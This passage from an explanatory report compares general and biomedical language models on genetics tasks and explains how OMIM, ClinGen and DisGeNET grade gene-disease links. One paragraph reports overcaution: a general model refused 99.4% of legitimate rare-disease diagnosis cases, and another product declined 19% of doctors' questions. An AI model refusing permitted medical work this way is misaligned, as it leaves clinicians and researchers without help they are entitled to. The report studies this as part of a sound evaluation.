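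GeneTuring is a weaker guide to gene-disease links, because its module on them gives credit for each gene named that OMIM links to the disease and deducts nothing for extra ones. A long list is also likely to include at least one of these OMIM genes, which is enough to avoid the overall ranking's penalty for completely wrong answers.

### Same model, before and after

Huang and colleagues tested 27 models, five of them biomedical, on their benchmark SciHorizon-Gene, which has more than 540,000 questions about some 190,000 human genes. They used a sample of 2,710 questions. They asked the multiple-choice questions several times with the options in a different order, so that a model could not gain by favouring the first option. The best specialised model overall was MedGemma 27B, which scored 41.3 out of 100, compared with 61.9 for GPT-5.

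That gap again mixes up training and size. Two pairs in the results come nearer to isolating the effect of biomedical training.

| Task | Mistral 7B | BioMistral 7B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name of a gene | 50.7 | 32.4 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| Synonyms | 44.7 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| Chromosome | 17.2 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
| Type of gene | 45.1 | 29.6 | 63.9 | 53.1 |
| Related proteins | 78.5 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 67.8 |
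| Tissues where the gene is active | 7.6 | 21.3 | 34.6 | 38.3 |
| Gene Ontology terms | 2.8 | 9.8 | no score | 16.3 |
| Summary of function | 25.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 | 31.8 |

In both pairs, the biomedical model did slightly worse on average than the general one. BioMistral averaged 33.6 over all eight tasks and Mistral 34.0. The published overall scores for MedGemma and Gemma are not comparable, because Gemma has no score for the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. On the other seven tasks, MedGemma averaged 44.9 and Gemma 47.7.

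The results for each task are more informative than the averages. Both biomedical versions did better on synonyms and on where a gene is active, which research papers discuss at length. Both did worse on full names, gene types and related proteins. Huang and colleagues suggest that biomedical papers and clinical notes contain little of the structured detail in a gene database, so a model trained on them has few chances to learn it. Training on one kind of text can also weaken what a model learned before, which may explain why scores for full names fell so far.

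Another result from the same study fits this explanation. When the researchers repeated some questions with PubMed abstracts about the gene in the prompt, the models gave fewer correct terms and more unsupported ones on the Gene Ontology questions. They seem to have picked up striking phrases from the abstracts without translating them into the official vocabulary. Papers appear to be a poor substitute for the database record, whether they are in the training data or the prompt.

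None of the eight tasks involves naming the gene that causes a disease. Examination questions are somewhat closer to that, since many concern inheritance and syndromes, and MedGemma did better on them than Gemma. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), by MedGemma's developers at Google, reports scores on a standard set of medical genetics questions. The MedGemma version with 4 billion weights got 83% right, against 74% for the Gemma model of the same size. With 27 billion weights, MedGemma got 97% and Gemma 91%. The larger MedGemma had extra computing time for each answer, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

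So the same biomedical training made a model better at answering genetics exam questions but worse at recalling the contents of a gene database. Large general models already have little room to improve on the exam questions. Sellergren and colleagues measured 99% for DeepSeek-R1 and 100% for OpenAI's o3, and *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* also reports high scores for GPT-5.1, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

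### The dispute over clinical products

Doctors mostly encounter specialised AI in commercial products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer medical questions for professionals. Their makers advertise specialised training data, retrieval from medical literature, or both. They keep the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how far either product is a specialised model and how far it is a model connected to outside sources. Studies of these products cover medicine in general, without separate results for genetics.

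In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which general models outperformed specialised ones. Dennstädt gives the scores in *Medicine*, a report for the German technology site heise.

| System | Licensing-exam questions (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' own questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
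| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Claude's and OpenEvidence's scores on the 500 exam questions differ by only three questions. The differences are much larger on HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians. For the last column, twelve physicians rated answers without knowing which system had written them. The answers were to 100 questions that doctors had asked the hospital's own GPT system. Google's AI search summaries scored 3.27, about the same as the two medical products. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of these questions, and the general models refused between 1% and 3%. The physicians found no significant difference in safety.

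Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that both companies objected to the study. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and it had declined. The researchers stand by their results and say they disclosed their interests as the rules required. The study's peer reviewers had already pointed out that general models may have seen the answers to the public benchmarks during training, and the researchers added the doctors' questions in response. Two experts not involved in the study told Spichak that these questions were its most convincing part.

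That same month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions from their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. All three general models had web search switched on, so a lack of access to sources does not explain their lower scores.

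This study has its own weaknesses. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey, although Feng and colleagues do not work for it and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians invited, 1.2% completed the survey. Physicians also tended to rate the longer answer as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points on HealthBench questions, which the company did not supply.

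Each study took its most realistic questions from users of one kind of system and found that kind better. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may ask different things of a general chatbot and a medical reference tool, in which case both results could be right. Adam Rodman, one of the experts Spichak interviewed, for example, uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

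A third comparison, from November 2026, adds limited support for the medical systems. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two medical and eight general systems on 1,536 Chinese-language items. The medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, had the highest overall scores, at 0.563 and 0.449, but the best general model, Kimi-K3, was close behind OpenEvidence at 0.446. OpenEvidence ranked first on cases built from real laboratory reports and seventh on cases that stated the clinical question outright. Zhao and colleagues write that two systems are too few to support a conclusion about medical systems as a class.

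The systems' results on citing sources matter more for someone who wants to check answers. In the laboratory cases, a response earned points for stating the rule that applied to the patient and naming a source for it. The systems got 16.5% of these points on average, and the best, Baichuan-M4, got 34.4%. Both medical and general systems did far better on multiple-choice questions about what the guidelines recommend, which every system answered correctly at least 97% of the time.

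### Med-PaLM 2 and Gemini on real genetic problems

In *Genetic Diagnosis and Discovery Enabled by Large Language Models*, Tu, Saab and colleagues (2026) used a specialised model and a general one to look for the gene behind a trait or disease. The specialised model was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medical text and on feedback from clinicians, and the general one was the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study can't show which is better because the two models were never given the same task.

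Med-PaLM 2 picked the right gene from lists of candidates for six mouse traits whose cause was already known. The researchers then gave it 14 candidate genes for early deafness in one strain of mice, and it chose Crym. When they shuffled the list and repeated the question 100 times, Crym was among the top five in 98 runs. They then edited embryos of that strain to give the mice a working copy of Crym, and these mice heard low frequencies better than unedited ones. The result is impressive, but the choice had support in the literature, since variants in the human version of the gene were known to cause deafness.

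Gemini ranked genes for 20 patients with hearing loss, after a separate program had narrowed tens of thousands of variants down to about 400 genes per person. It drew on retrieved papers, which it cited. Two specialists agreed, fully or tentatively, with 18 of the 20 results. Later follow-up showed that the variants proposed for three patients were not the cause of their hearing loss, so a result could be wrong even when the specialists agreed with it.

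For six more patients with rare diseases, Tu and colleagues compared Gemini's rankings with and without scores from CADD, a program that estimates how damaging a variant is.

| Gene responsible | Gemini's rank for it without CADD | With CADD |
|---|---|---|
| IRAK4 | 2 | 1 |
| ODC1 | 25 | 14 |
| CDKL5 | 39 | 1 |
| ADSS1 | 2 | 2 |
| RHOBTB2 | 7 | 2 |
| POLR3A | 8 | 1 |

Both columns show results from the same model. For four of the six patients, the causal gene moved up or stayed where it was once the prompt contained better data. The other two patients had variants that CADD could not score, in ODC1 and CDKL5, so some of the change in those genes' ranks must have another cause. The paper's text reports first place for five of the six patients, but its table, the source of these rankings, shows first place for three and second place for two. Six patients are too few for firm conclusions.

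Advanced Science News' *AI pipelines correctly identify genetic basis for disease even without medical training* (2026) correctly emphasises that Gemini had no medical fine-tuning. But Gemini also had a filtered list of genes and relevant papers, which Med-PaLM 2 did not need for its much shorter lists. The study shows that medical training isn't necessary for this work, but not whether it would have helped.

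Medical training didn't prevent confusion between similar gene symbols either. Tu and colleagues trace a false link between the gene Med1 and hearing loss to a different gene, MED12, whose variants do cause hearing loss. They write Med1 in the style used for mouse genes, so the error probably came from Med-PaLM 2. They trace another false link to a document containing more than 40 unrelated conference abstracts, which placed a gene from one abstract close to a disease from another in the training text.

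### When a specialised model is still worth using

Privacy is the most common argument for a specialised model, but it is only a reason to choose a local one. A hospital that isn't allowed to send a patient's genetic data to an outside company can run MedGemma on its own computers, but it can also run general models with downloadable weights, such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen. Biomedical training matters only for the choice among local models.

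At that size the biomedical version often does better on medical questions. In the study by Sellergren and colleagues, physicians found factual errors in 15.4% of the answers from the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma and 18.5% of those from the matching Gemma. On a hard set of questions that require telling a correct answer from a plausible false one, MedGemma scored 0.50 and Gemma 0.09. Sellergren and colleagues also found that MedGemma can be the better starting point for further training on a medical task when few examples are available. For a gene's full name or type, Huang and colleagues' results favour Gemma, but a database lookup is better than either.

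A local model is also under its user's control, which can matter more than a few points of accuracy. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5 a set of 1,122 rare-disease cases, each a list of symptoms with a request for ten possible diagnoses. It refused 99.4% of them. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none, and Claude Opus 4.8 included the right diagnosis in its ten for 56.8% of the cases. When the researchers repeated the refused cases with a reworded prompt, Fable 5 still refused 90.7%. In the few it answered, its first diagnosis was right 39.4% of the time, a higher rate than any other model's on the full set, though these may have been easier cases. Later versions may behave differently, but users of a hosted model can't control that. Hosted products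 can also change without notice. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by date, because it has no version number. A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it, so an error rate measured once remains valid for that model and that kind of question.

The price difference between a small local model and a leading hosted one hardly matters for a handful of questions, but it does for processing a hundred thousand abstracts. Lyu and colleagues used only one wording per question for GPT-4 because of the cost.

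Large-scale work of that kind is usually narrow, which gives specialisation its best chance. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026) tested models on finding statements in the literature that link a variant to a phenotype. For deciding whether a sentence asserted a link, the best system without further training was OpenAI's general model o1, with an F1 of 0.89 when given a few examples in the prompt. Grading the strength of the asserted link, which separates a cause from a mere association, was much harder. The best result was 0.60, from a version of Gemini 2.0 Pro with further training on the task, so even a specially trained model was often wrong.

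How much a model gains from further training also depends on the training examples. *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026) describes models trained on questions and answers about software for genetic analysis. Most improved little. One, BioStarsGPT, gave a conceptually correct answer to 59% of 142 test questions. It failed when asked to compare two tools, because its training data only described tools one at a time. Another, PRSGPT, sometimes mixed up LDPred and LDPred2, two programs with nearly the same name, much as other models mix up related genes.

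## What an OMIM entry asserts and how expert panels grade the evidence

Lyu and colleagues and Shang and colleagues used OMIM as the answer key for their questions about genes and diseases. OMIM is a reasonable choice, but some of its gene-disease links are based on many unrelated patients and others on a single family, and the notation that distinguishes them is easy to miss. ClinGen's expert panels grade links on a more detailed scale but have graded far fewer.

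### Who writes OMIM

OMIM began as a book, first published in 1966 by Victor McKusick of Johns Hopkins University, with 1,486 entries and no genes. The catalogue went online in 1987. In April 2026, OMIM's scientific director, Hamosh, put its size at 28,147 entries, with about 250 new phenotypes a year, in her talk *Phenotyping patients to characterize disorders and establish disease genes*. More than 17,800 of the entries describe genes or other functional stretches of DNA. OMIM's statistics showed 7,091 phenotypes with a known molecular basis on 26 January 2026, up from 2,949 fifteen years earlier, according to the university course page *How many diseases are linked to specific genes?* (2026).

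OMIM has a small staff. Hamosh listed 13 people, including three science writers and one curator, plus outside specialists who have written for OMIM over the years. The staff work from peer-reviewed papers, which they find by reviewing more than 45 journals, searching PubMed and other collections, and following up suggestions from users (Amberger, Bocchini and colleagues, 2014, *OMIM.org*). They give priority to papers that add significantly to what is known about a gene and its phenotype, so an entry is a selective summary of the literature.

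Much of this is manual work. Hamosh showed how the staff prepare a paper's table of patients for the science writer, using yellow to mark features that are present and blue to mark those that are absent. One table was too big to assess on a computer screen, so they laid it out on the floor.

### Reading an entry

OMIM has separate entries for genes and phenotypes, because different variants in one gene can cause different diseases. Some CFTR variants, for instance, cause cystic fibrosis, while others cause only pancreatitis or a form of male infertility. Every entry has a permanent six-digit number, which starts with 3 for the X chromosome, 4 for the Y chromosome, 5 for mitochondrial DNA, and 1, 2 or 6 for all other entries. A model that gives PSEN1, a gene on chromosome 14, a number starting with 3 must be wrong. A decimal point and four more digits identify a variant within a gene's entry.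 For example, 141900.0243 is the sickle-cell variant of haemoglobin.

The symbol before the number shows what kind of entry it is.

| Symbol | What the entry describes |
|---|---|
| * | A gene |
| # | A phenotype whose molecular basis is known |
| + | A gene and its phenotype together (91 entries in 2014, and falling) |
| % | A phenotype with single-gene inheritance but no molecular basis found yet |
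| None | A phenotype that may be a single-gene disorder |

These symbols help catch a mistake that a simple search would miss. If a model gives 104311 as the OMIM number for familial Alzheimer's disease, the number exists and its entry looks relevant, but the asterisk shows that it belongs to the gene PSEN1, not the disease.

A table near the top of a gene's entry lists the phenotypes that OMIM's staff have connected with the gene, and a phenotype's entry has a similar table of genes. These tables are the place to check a claimed link. Finding both names on the same page is much weaker evidence, because the text below the table also covers animal experiments and, in some entries, includes a section headed "Associations Pending Confirmation". An entry's list of variants can also mislead, because the staff classify some of them as "of unknown significance".

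Each row of the table includes a number from 1 to 4, the phenotype mapping key.

| Key | How the disorder came to be on OMIM's map |
|---|---|
| 1 | Through an association with a gene, with the underlying defect unknown |
| 2 | Through linkage (tracking which stretch of DNA relatives with the disorder share) or another statistical method, with no mutation found |
| 3 | Through a mutation found in the gene |
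| 4 | Through the loss or duplication of several neighbouring genes |

The key does not rank confidence, so a 4 is no stronger than a 3. Even a 3 does not guarantee that the gene causes the disease, so the reader also needs to check the marks around the disease's name. Braces mean that variants in the gene affect the risk of a complex disease. For example, the gene HMGA1 is listed with "{Type 2 diabetes mellitus, susceptibility to}" and a key of 3. Square brackets mark "nondiseases", most of which are harmless variations that produce an unusual laboratory result. A question mark means that the link between the gene and the disease is provisional.

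### A question mark that disappears

The gene map that OMIM issued as a file in April 2023 contains this line:

| Phenotype | Gene symbols | Gene's number | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ?Acne inversa, familial, 3, 613737 (3) | PSEN1, AD3, ACNINV3 | 104311 | 14q24.2 |

This line links PSEN1, a gene known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, to acne inversa, a chronic skin disease that causes painful lumps. The 3 in brackets means that researchers found a PSEN1 mutation in someone with the disease, and the question mark means that only one family or one patient supports the link. Only the question mark distinguishes this line from one for a thoroughly established cause, so a reader who knew only that 3 means "molecular basis known" would conclude that PSEN1 is a proven cause of acne inversa.

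The column of gene symbols also mixes current symbols with old ones, so the same symbol can refer to different genes. AGS1, for example, appears beside both JAG1 and TREX1. Searching by number avoids this confusion.

Amberger and colleagues describe the rules, dating from January 2013, by which OMIM staff mark a provisional link between a gene and a disease with a question mark. The staff accept a link without one if several unrelated patients have harmful variants in the same gene, if the variants are inherited along with the disease in families with several affected members, or if a statistically significant number of patients have a *de novo* variant, one that neither parent carries. They accept a link provisionally if it rests on a single family with supporting laboratory evidence, or on a single patient with robust laboratory evidence, and remove the question mark when further support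 appears. In 2014 they were still applying these rules to older entries, so the lack of a question mark on an old link is only weak evidence that the link is well supported.

Hamosh's advice to researchers in 2026 was more demanding. She asked them to show that healthy relatives do not carry the variant if they claim that everyone with it becomes ill. In her view, a *de novo* variant is "not enough", and laboratory evidence is essential when symptoms are non-specific, as they are in many disorders of brain development.

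Software can lose a question mark that a reader would notice. The Monarch Initiative, a project that combines genetic databases, converts the lines of OMIM's gene map into simple statements about a gene and a disease. According to Monarch Initiative's *OMIM Gene-to-Disease Ingest*, a line with key 3 and no braces becomes a statement that the gene "causes" the disease. The same document defines the question mark as "provisional relationship", but the conversion rule makes no exception for it, so the line above becomes "PSEN1 causes acne inversa". The program produced 7,657 statements, of which 6,999 (91%) use "causes". A later description, Monarch Initiative's *OMIM*, makes the easy mistake of calling the mapping key a "confidence level".

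Another program, which processes OMIM's links after they have passed through an NCBI database, sometimes labels them differently. Monarch Initiative's *Comparison with HPOA ETL Process* matched 15,352 statements from the two programs and found that in 8.9% of them one had "causes" where the other had "contributes to". When a connected model reports a causal link and credits OMIM, the word "causes" may therefore come from a conversion program rather than from OMIM's staff, which readers can check by opening the OMIM entry.

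Copying also means that some agreement between databases confirms nothing. Mondo, a standard vocabulary of disease names, takes most of its gene-disease links from OMIM and adds them automatically (Mondo, 2025). A link that appears in OMIM, Mondo and Monarch may therefore come from a single OMIM entry.

### What OMIM leaves open

OMIM does not grade its links beyond the question mark. A link supported by three families looks the same in the table as one supported by a thousand patients, and the reader has to read the text and its references to tell them apart.

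OMIM's main subject is single-gene disorders. Its gene map does include many risk factors, but some of those lines name no gene. Several for schizophrenia, for example, identify only a region of a chromosome. The 91 places in the genome that Bellenguez and colleagues associated with dementia are outside OMIM's main purpose, so a checker should look for them in a database of association studies.

A link between a gene and a disease may be real even if OMIM doesn't list it. The staff may not have reached the paper, may have judged its evidence too weak, or may have filed the disease under another name. An empty search therefore supports only the conclusion that OMIM has no record of the link. It means even less for variants, because OMIM includes only selected examples for most genes, such as the first to be discovered or one with an unusual effect, even though it had more than 36,000 variants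 in total in April 2026. ClinVar is the better place to look up a variant.

A disagreement over names can also look like an error. OMIM divides clinically similar diseases by gene, numbers them, and groups them into a "phenotypic series". The series for Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders, has 23 entries. A model that names one correct gene for "Ehlers-Danlos syndrome" will match one entry and miss the others, so it is fairer to check the answer against the whole series. Hamosh's rule for separating diseases requires a new disorder to have distinct features, a different course, or a different inheritance pattern or mechanism; greater severity alone is not enough.

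Some very old OMIM entries are based on little evidence. Mondo's curators can leave out a disease that has been in OMIM for more than 20 years if it was limited to one or two families and nobody has reported another case since. They have left out OMIM's entry for central sleep apnoea for this reason.

### Access, downloads and AI

Anyone can read OMIM online free of charge, as Rutgers University Libraries' *OMIM* confirms, but copying it in bulk is restricted. Johns Hopkins owns the copyright, and licensing fees pay for part of the work, alongside a US government grant and donations, according to OMIM's home page (2023). Monarch notes that downloading the gene map requires an access key. An older copy of OMIM's download page, reproduced in the Chinese-language guide *数据库OMIM数据下载说明*, describes registration followed by a review, after which single users at academic, non-profit and government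 institutions could download the files without a licence. Only one file, which matches OMIM's numbers to gene symbols and other databases' identifiers, was open to everyone without registration. A service built on the data may need a licence. The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre, obtained the OMIM data for its public search tool under a licence from Johns Hopkins.

A website's robots.txt file lists what automated visitors may collect. StackFox's *omim.org* (2026) found in February 2026 that OMIM's file blocks all automated visitors, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. A chatbot that respects the file cannot open an OMIM entry. If it states what OMIM contains, it is relying on what it learned in training or on another site's copy, so the user should check the entry directly.

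The file governs automated collection. It does not settle whether a registered user may put downloaded records into a model's prompt or training data. OMIM's use agreement covers the downloads, and anyone planning either use should get an answer from Johns Hopkins first, particularly if the system will serve other people.

### How ClinGen grades a link

ClinGen's panels assess whether harmful variants in a given gene cause a given disease and assign each gene-disease pair a validity class. In April 2026, ClinGen had 45 active panels doing this work in 17 clinical fields, according to Riggs (2026), in *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*. More than 2,700 people from 76 countries contribute to the project as a whole. Its funding at the time ran only through 2026, so the date of any grade is worth checking from now on.

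ClinGen's *About Gene-Disease Clinical Validity Curation* describes the procedure. Curators first search the literature and decide which disease they are grading, using Mondo's names. They then enter and score each piece of evidence, and the software adds up the points and assigns a provisional class. The panel can change that class before approving and publishing it.

Expert panels award up to 12 points for genetic evidence and up to 6 for experimental evidence. Genetic evidence comes from patients with variants in the gene, families in which a variant and the disease occur together, and studies that compare patients with healthy controls. A variant that plainly disrupts the gene is more convincing than one with an unclear effect, and so is a *de novo* variant, provided that the parents had the appropriate tests. Experimental evidence comes from laboratory work, such as studies of cells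 or animals with an altered copy of the gene.

The thresholds and examples below come from version 9 of ClinGen's *Gene Clinical Validity Curation Process Standard Operating Procedure* (2022), except the lower limit for "limited", which comes from a Broad Institute curation template. ClinGen has since published version 10, and anyone scoring evidence should use the latest version.

| Class | Points | What it means | Example |
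|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive | 12 or more | Repeated findings that have held up, generally in at least two publications over at least three years | HTT and Huntington disease |
| Strong | 12 or more | Strong support from at least two separate studies | RAC2 and an immune deficiency |
| Moderate | 7 to 11 | Some convincing genetic evidence, possibly without independent confirmation | SCN1B and a form of epilepsy |
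| Limited | 0.1 to 6 | A plausible link with too little evidence | A single patient with a rare, distinctive condition and a *de novo* variant |
| No known disease relationship | None | No published claim that a variant in the gene causes disease in people | |
| Disputed | No threshold | Contradictory evidence, or a weak original case, puts the claim in doubt | |
| Refuted | No threshold | The evidence against the claim clearly outweighs the evidence for it | |

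Both "strong" and "definitive" require 12 points, and the difference between them is time. If researchers connected a gene with a disease only last year, the link generally can't be classed as "definitive" yet, however good the evidence. Model output that describes such a link as definitively established is therefore an overstatement, even though the link may well be true.

The rules also prevent laboratory findings alone from establishing a link between a gene and a disease. The findings in mice without SMPD3 that made GPT-4's suggestion look plausible would count as experimental evidence, but without a published claim that variants in the gene cause disease in people, a panel would classify the link as "no known disease relationship". A language model that reasons from a gene's function to a disease often has only this kind of support.

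"Disputed" and "refuted" are the most useful classes for catching errors because they are explicit evidence against a link, which absence from OMIM never is. Contradictory evidence might be, for example, a finding that a supposedly harmful variant is just as common in healthy people. Most disputed links also have some evidence in their favour, so the panel has to weigh the two sides rather than simply subtract points. A model can easily repeat a disputed or refuted claim because the paper that first made it remains in the literature after experts have stopped believing it.

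A validity class measures only the strength of the evidence. A gene with a definitive link to a disease may account for very few patients, and its harmful variants may have low penetrance. Curators collect the most pertinent evidence rather than reviewing everything published, so two links with the same point total can have very different amounts of research behind them.

The main limitation is coverage. By January 2024 the panels had graded 2,420 gene-disease relationships, according to the ClinGen Consortium's *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)* (2025). Two years later, OMIM listed roughly three times as many phenotypes with a known molecular basis. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because ClinGen sometimes treats as one disease what OMIM divides into several, but a large share of OMIM's links clearly have no ClinGen grade. The lack of a grade is not evidence against a link,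 and a checker should not confuse it with "no known disease relationship", which is a grade.

ClinGen publishes its results without restrictions on their use, and OMIM displays them, so a reader who finds a gene-disease link in OMIM can often go straight to ClinGen's grade for it.

### When the experts disagree

Other groups also grade gene-disease links, including Genomics England, PanelApp Australia and the British project Gene2Phenotype. They used to have different scales, so one group's "probable" was hard to compare with another's "moderate". The Gene Curation Coalition (GenCC) brought them together to agree on common terms. The paper *The Gene Curation Coalition* reports that members drafted shared definitions and narrowed the list of terms in three rounds of a Delphi survey, a method in which experts vote repeatedly on a question. The resulting scale is close to ClinGen's but adds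 a class, "supportive", for sources that endorse a link without grading it further.

GenCC's website shows each group's grade for a link but no combined verdict, so a reader may see that one group rates a link as moderate and another disputes it. Comparing the exact disease, inheritance pattern and date of each grade can help show whether the groups really disagree. One panel may have graded a narrower form of the disease, or done its work before an important paper came out. If the difference remains, a model's flat statement that the gene causes the disease is overconfident, whichever group is right.

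GenCC's data are in the public domain, which makes them easier than OMIM's to use in an automated check, but GenCC's downloads leave out OMIM's data because of licensing restrictions. OMIM belongs to the coalition, though in December 2025 its page on the GenCC site still carried the notice "Submission Coming Soon". A link missing from a GenCC download may therefore still be in OMIM, and a program that checks a model's answers against the download alone would wrongly count some of them as unsupported.

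## What DisGeNET records and how to read its score

DisGeNET collects weak evidence as well as strong, so it often includes gene-disease links that OMIM does not list and ClinGen has not graded. It combines expert-curated databases with animal studies, clinical trials, links that software infers from other data, and text-mined links, which software extracts from publications without expert review of each case. An expert panel may have accepted a listed gene as a cause of the disease, or a program may only have found one sentence connecting the two names.

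Text mining has supplied most of the links. DisGeNET's *Original Data Sources*, which describes version 7.0 from 2020, lists 1,134,942 gene-disease links, of which 84,038 (7%) came from curated databases and 858,354 (76%) from text mining. About 70% of the links had no source except the literature, according to the documentation of obnb, a software package that uses the data. The database has since grown to more than 30 million associations, according to DISGENET's guide for users of the R programming language, though this total includes variants as well as genes.

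### Ownership and access

DisGeNET started in 2010. Its developers founded a company, MedBioinformatics, in 2020 to serve commercial users, and later merged the academic site into the company's platform, which spells the name DISGENET. The company updates the data quarterly and announced new versions on 17 April, 9 June and 22 September 2026. A journal article about an unrelated database, DisGeNet, drew an *Expression of Concern* (2025) over that database's unattributed similarities to an existing one.

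Researchers at academic institutions can apply for a free licence for non-commercial work, and DISGENET promises a decision within seven days. The free licence covers only curated data. According to DISGENET's *What is the difference between curated and text-mined data?*, text-mined links require a paid plan. Anyone working for a commercial company needs a commercial licence, and DISGENET's *Do I need a commercial license?* states that the standard licences forbid redistributing any part of the data. A seven-day trial shows only the top 30 results of each search. Two people on different plans can therefore get different results for the same pair on the same day.

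### How the score adds up

DisGeNET scores each gene-disease link by adding up five components. DISGENET's *What are the GDA Score & VDA Score?* lists the sources and the maximum for each component.

| Component | Sources | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | ClinGen, GenCC, ClinVar, Orphanet, UniProt, PsyGeNET (psychiatric disorders), ClinPGX (drug response), MGD (mouse genome database, human data) | 0.70 |
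| Literature | Text-mined publications | 0.40 |
| Inferred | GWAS Catalog, PheWAS Catalog, FinnGen and UK Biobank (population studies), Human Phenotype Ontology, ChEMBL (drug targets) | 0.25 |
| Clinical trials | ClinicalTrials.gov | 0.10 |
| Animal models | MGD (mouse data), RGD (rat data), text-mined animal studies | 0.10 |

The maximums add up to 1.55. The company used to cap every score at 1 but has removed that limit, so some older descriptions give the wrong range.

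Three examples from the company's documentation show how the points add up. The earlier figures come from a DISGENET post written when the limit still applied.

| Gene and disease | Curated | Literature | Animal models | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMX1B and nail-patella syndrome, earlier | 0.6 (4 databases) | 0.3 (62 papers) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| LMX1B and nail-patella syndrome, June 2026 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
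| CARD10 and primary open-angle glaucoma, earlier | 0.4 (1 database) | 0.2 (3 papers) | 0 | 0.6 |
| CARD10 and primary open-angle glaucoma, June 2026 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| WDR36 and primary congenital glaucoma, June 2026 | 0 | 0.1 (1 paper) | 0 | 0.1 |

The components for LMX1B in June 2026 add up to 1.1, not 1.2. The missing 0.1 may come from inferred evidence, which does not appear in the example.

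The points do not rise in proportion to the evidence. In the earlier examples, the first curated database added 0.4, while four databases together added only 0.6. Three papers added 0.2, and 62 papers added 0.3. A score of 0.5, which the company describes as moderate confidence, can therefore come from one database and a few papers. Since version 26.1, users can click on a score to see its components, which are more informative than the total.

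The normalised score puts every link on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

In DISGENET's example, five Alzheimer's genes (APP, APOE, MAPT, TREM2 and ABCA7) all scored 1.0 under the old limit and now score between 1.20 and 1.35, or 0.77 to 0.87 on the normalised scale. These figures fit an ordinary scale running from about 0 to 1.55, so dividing an ordinary score by 1.55 gives approximately the normalised one. A cut-off of 0.7 on the normalised scale corresponds to about 1.09 on the ordinary scale, so it is much stricter than an ordinary cut-off of 0.7. An old program that requests scores "from 0.8 to 1" could now miss the best-supported links.

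### A high score does not mean a cause

The score summarises the amount and type of evidence for an association. It can reach 1.55, so it is not the probability that the gene causes the disease. APP, a causal gene for familial Alzheimer's, and APOE, a risk gene, both have scores in the narrow range above.

The R guide contains more examples, all from before the company removed the limit. LEPR is the gene for the receptor for leptin, a hormone that controls appetite. Harmful variants in it cause leptin receptor deficiency, a rare single-gene form of severe obesity. LEPR's ten highest-scoring links include high blood pressure (0.85) and being overweight (0.80), but not leptin receptor deficiency. For breast cancer, ESR1 scores 1.00 and BRCA1 0.90. Inherited BRCA1 variants greatly increase a woman's risk of breast cancer, whereas ESR1 is best known as the gene for the oestrogen receptor, which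 the drug tamoxifen targets. A search for schizophrenia, a complex disease, returns 157 genes from curated sources with scores of 0.8 or more.

Some components have little to do with inherited causes. DISGENET's *Evidence Through Time* explains that ChEMBL links arise when a drug for a disease acts on the protein made by a gene. These links would exist even if no variant in the gene affected anyone's risk. Links from the Human Phenotype Ontology can be indirect. For example, if a gene is linked to a syndrome that often involves deafness, it also gets a link to deafness. For association studies, version 7.0 accepted results with a p-value below one in a million, a threshold 20 times looser than the usual one.

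None of the components subtracts points for contradictory findings. A separate number, the evidence index, covers those:

evidence index = publications that support the link ÷ all publications counted

An index of 1 means that every counted publication reported a link, and a blank means that nobody has calculated the index. In one of the guide's searches, LEPR and obesity have a score of 1.0 and an index of 0.88, so about 12% of the counted publications reported no link. In version 7.0 the index covered only text-mined publications and PsyGeNET, and experts had checked only the PsyGeNET part. In April 2026, DISGENET's *From Data to Decision* introduced a related label, "polarity", which marks each piece of evidence as a positive or negative finding.

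The evidence itself is still worth reading. The guide's list of publications supporting the link between LEPR and leptin receptor deficiency includes a 1997 paper with "lack of association to juvenile onset obesity" in its title. Another entry, labelled as evidence of a causal mutation, is a study of mice.

### How a famous gene confirms almost anything

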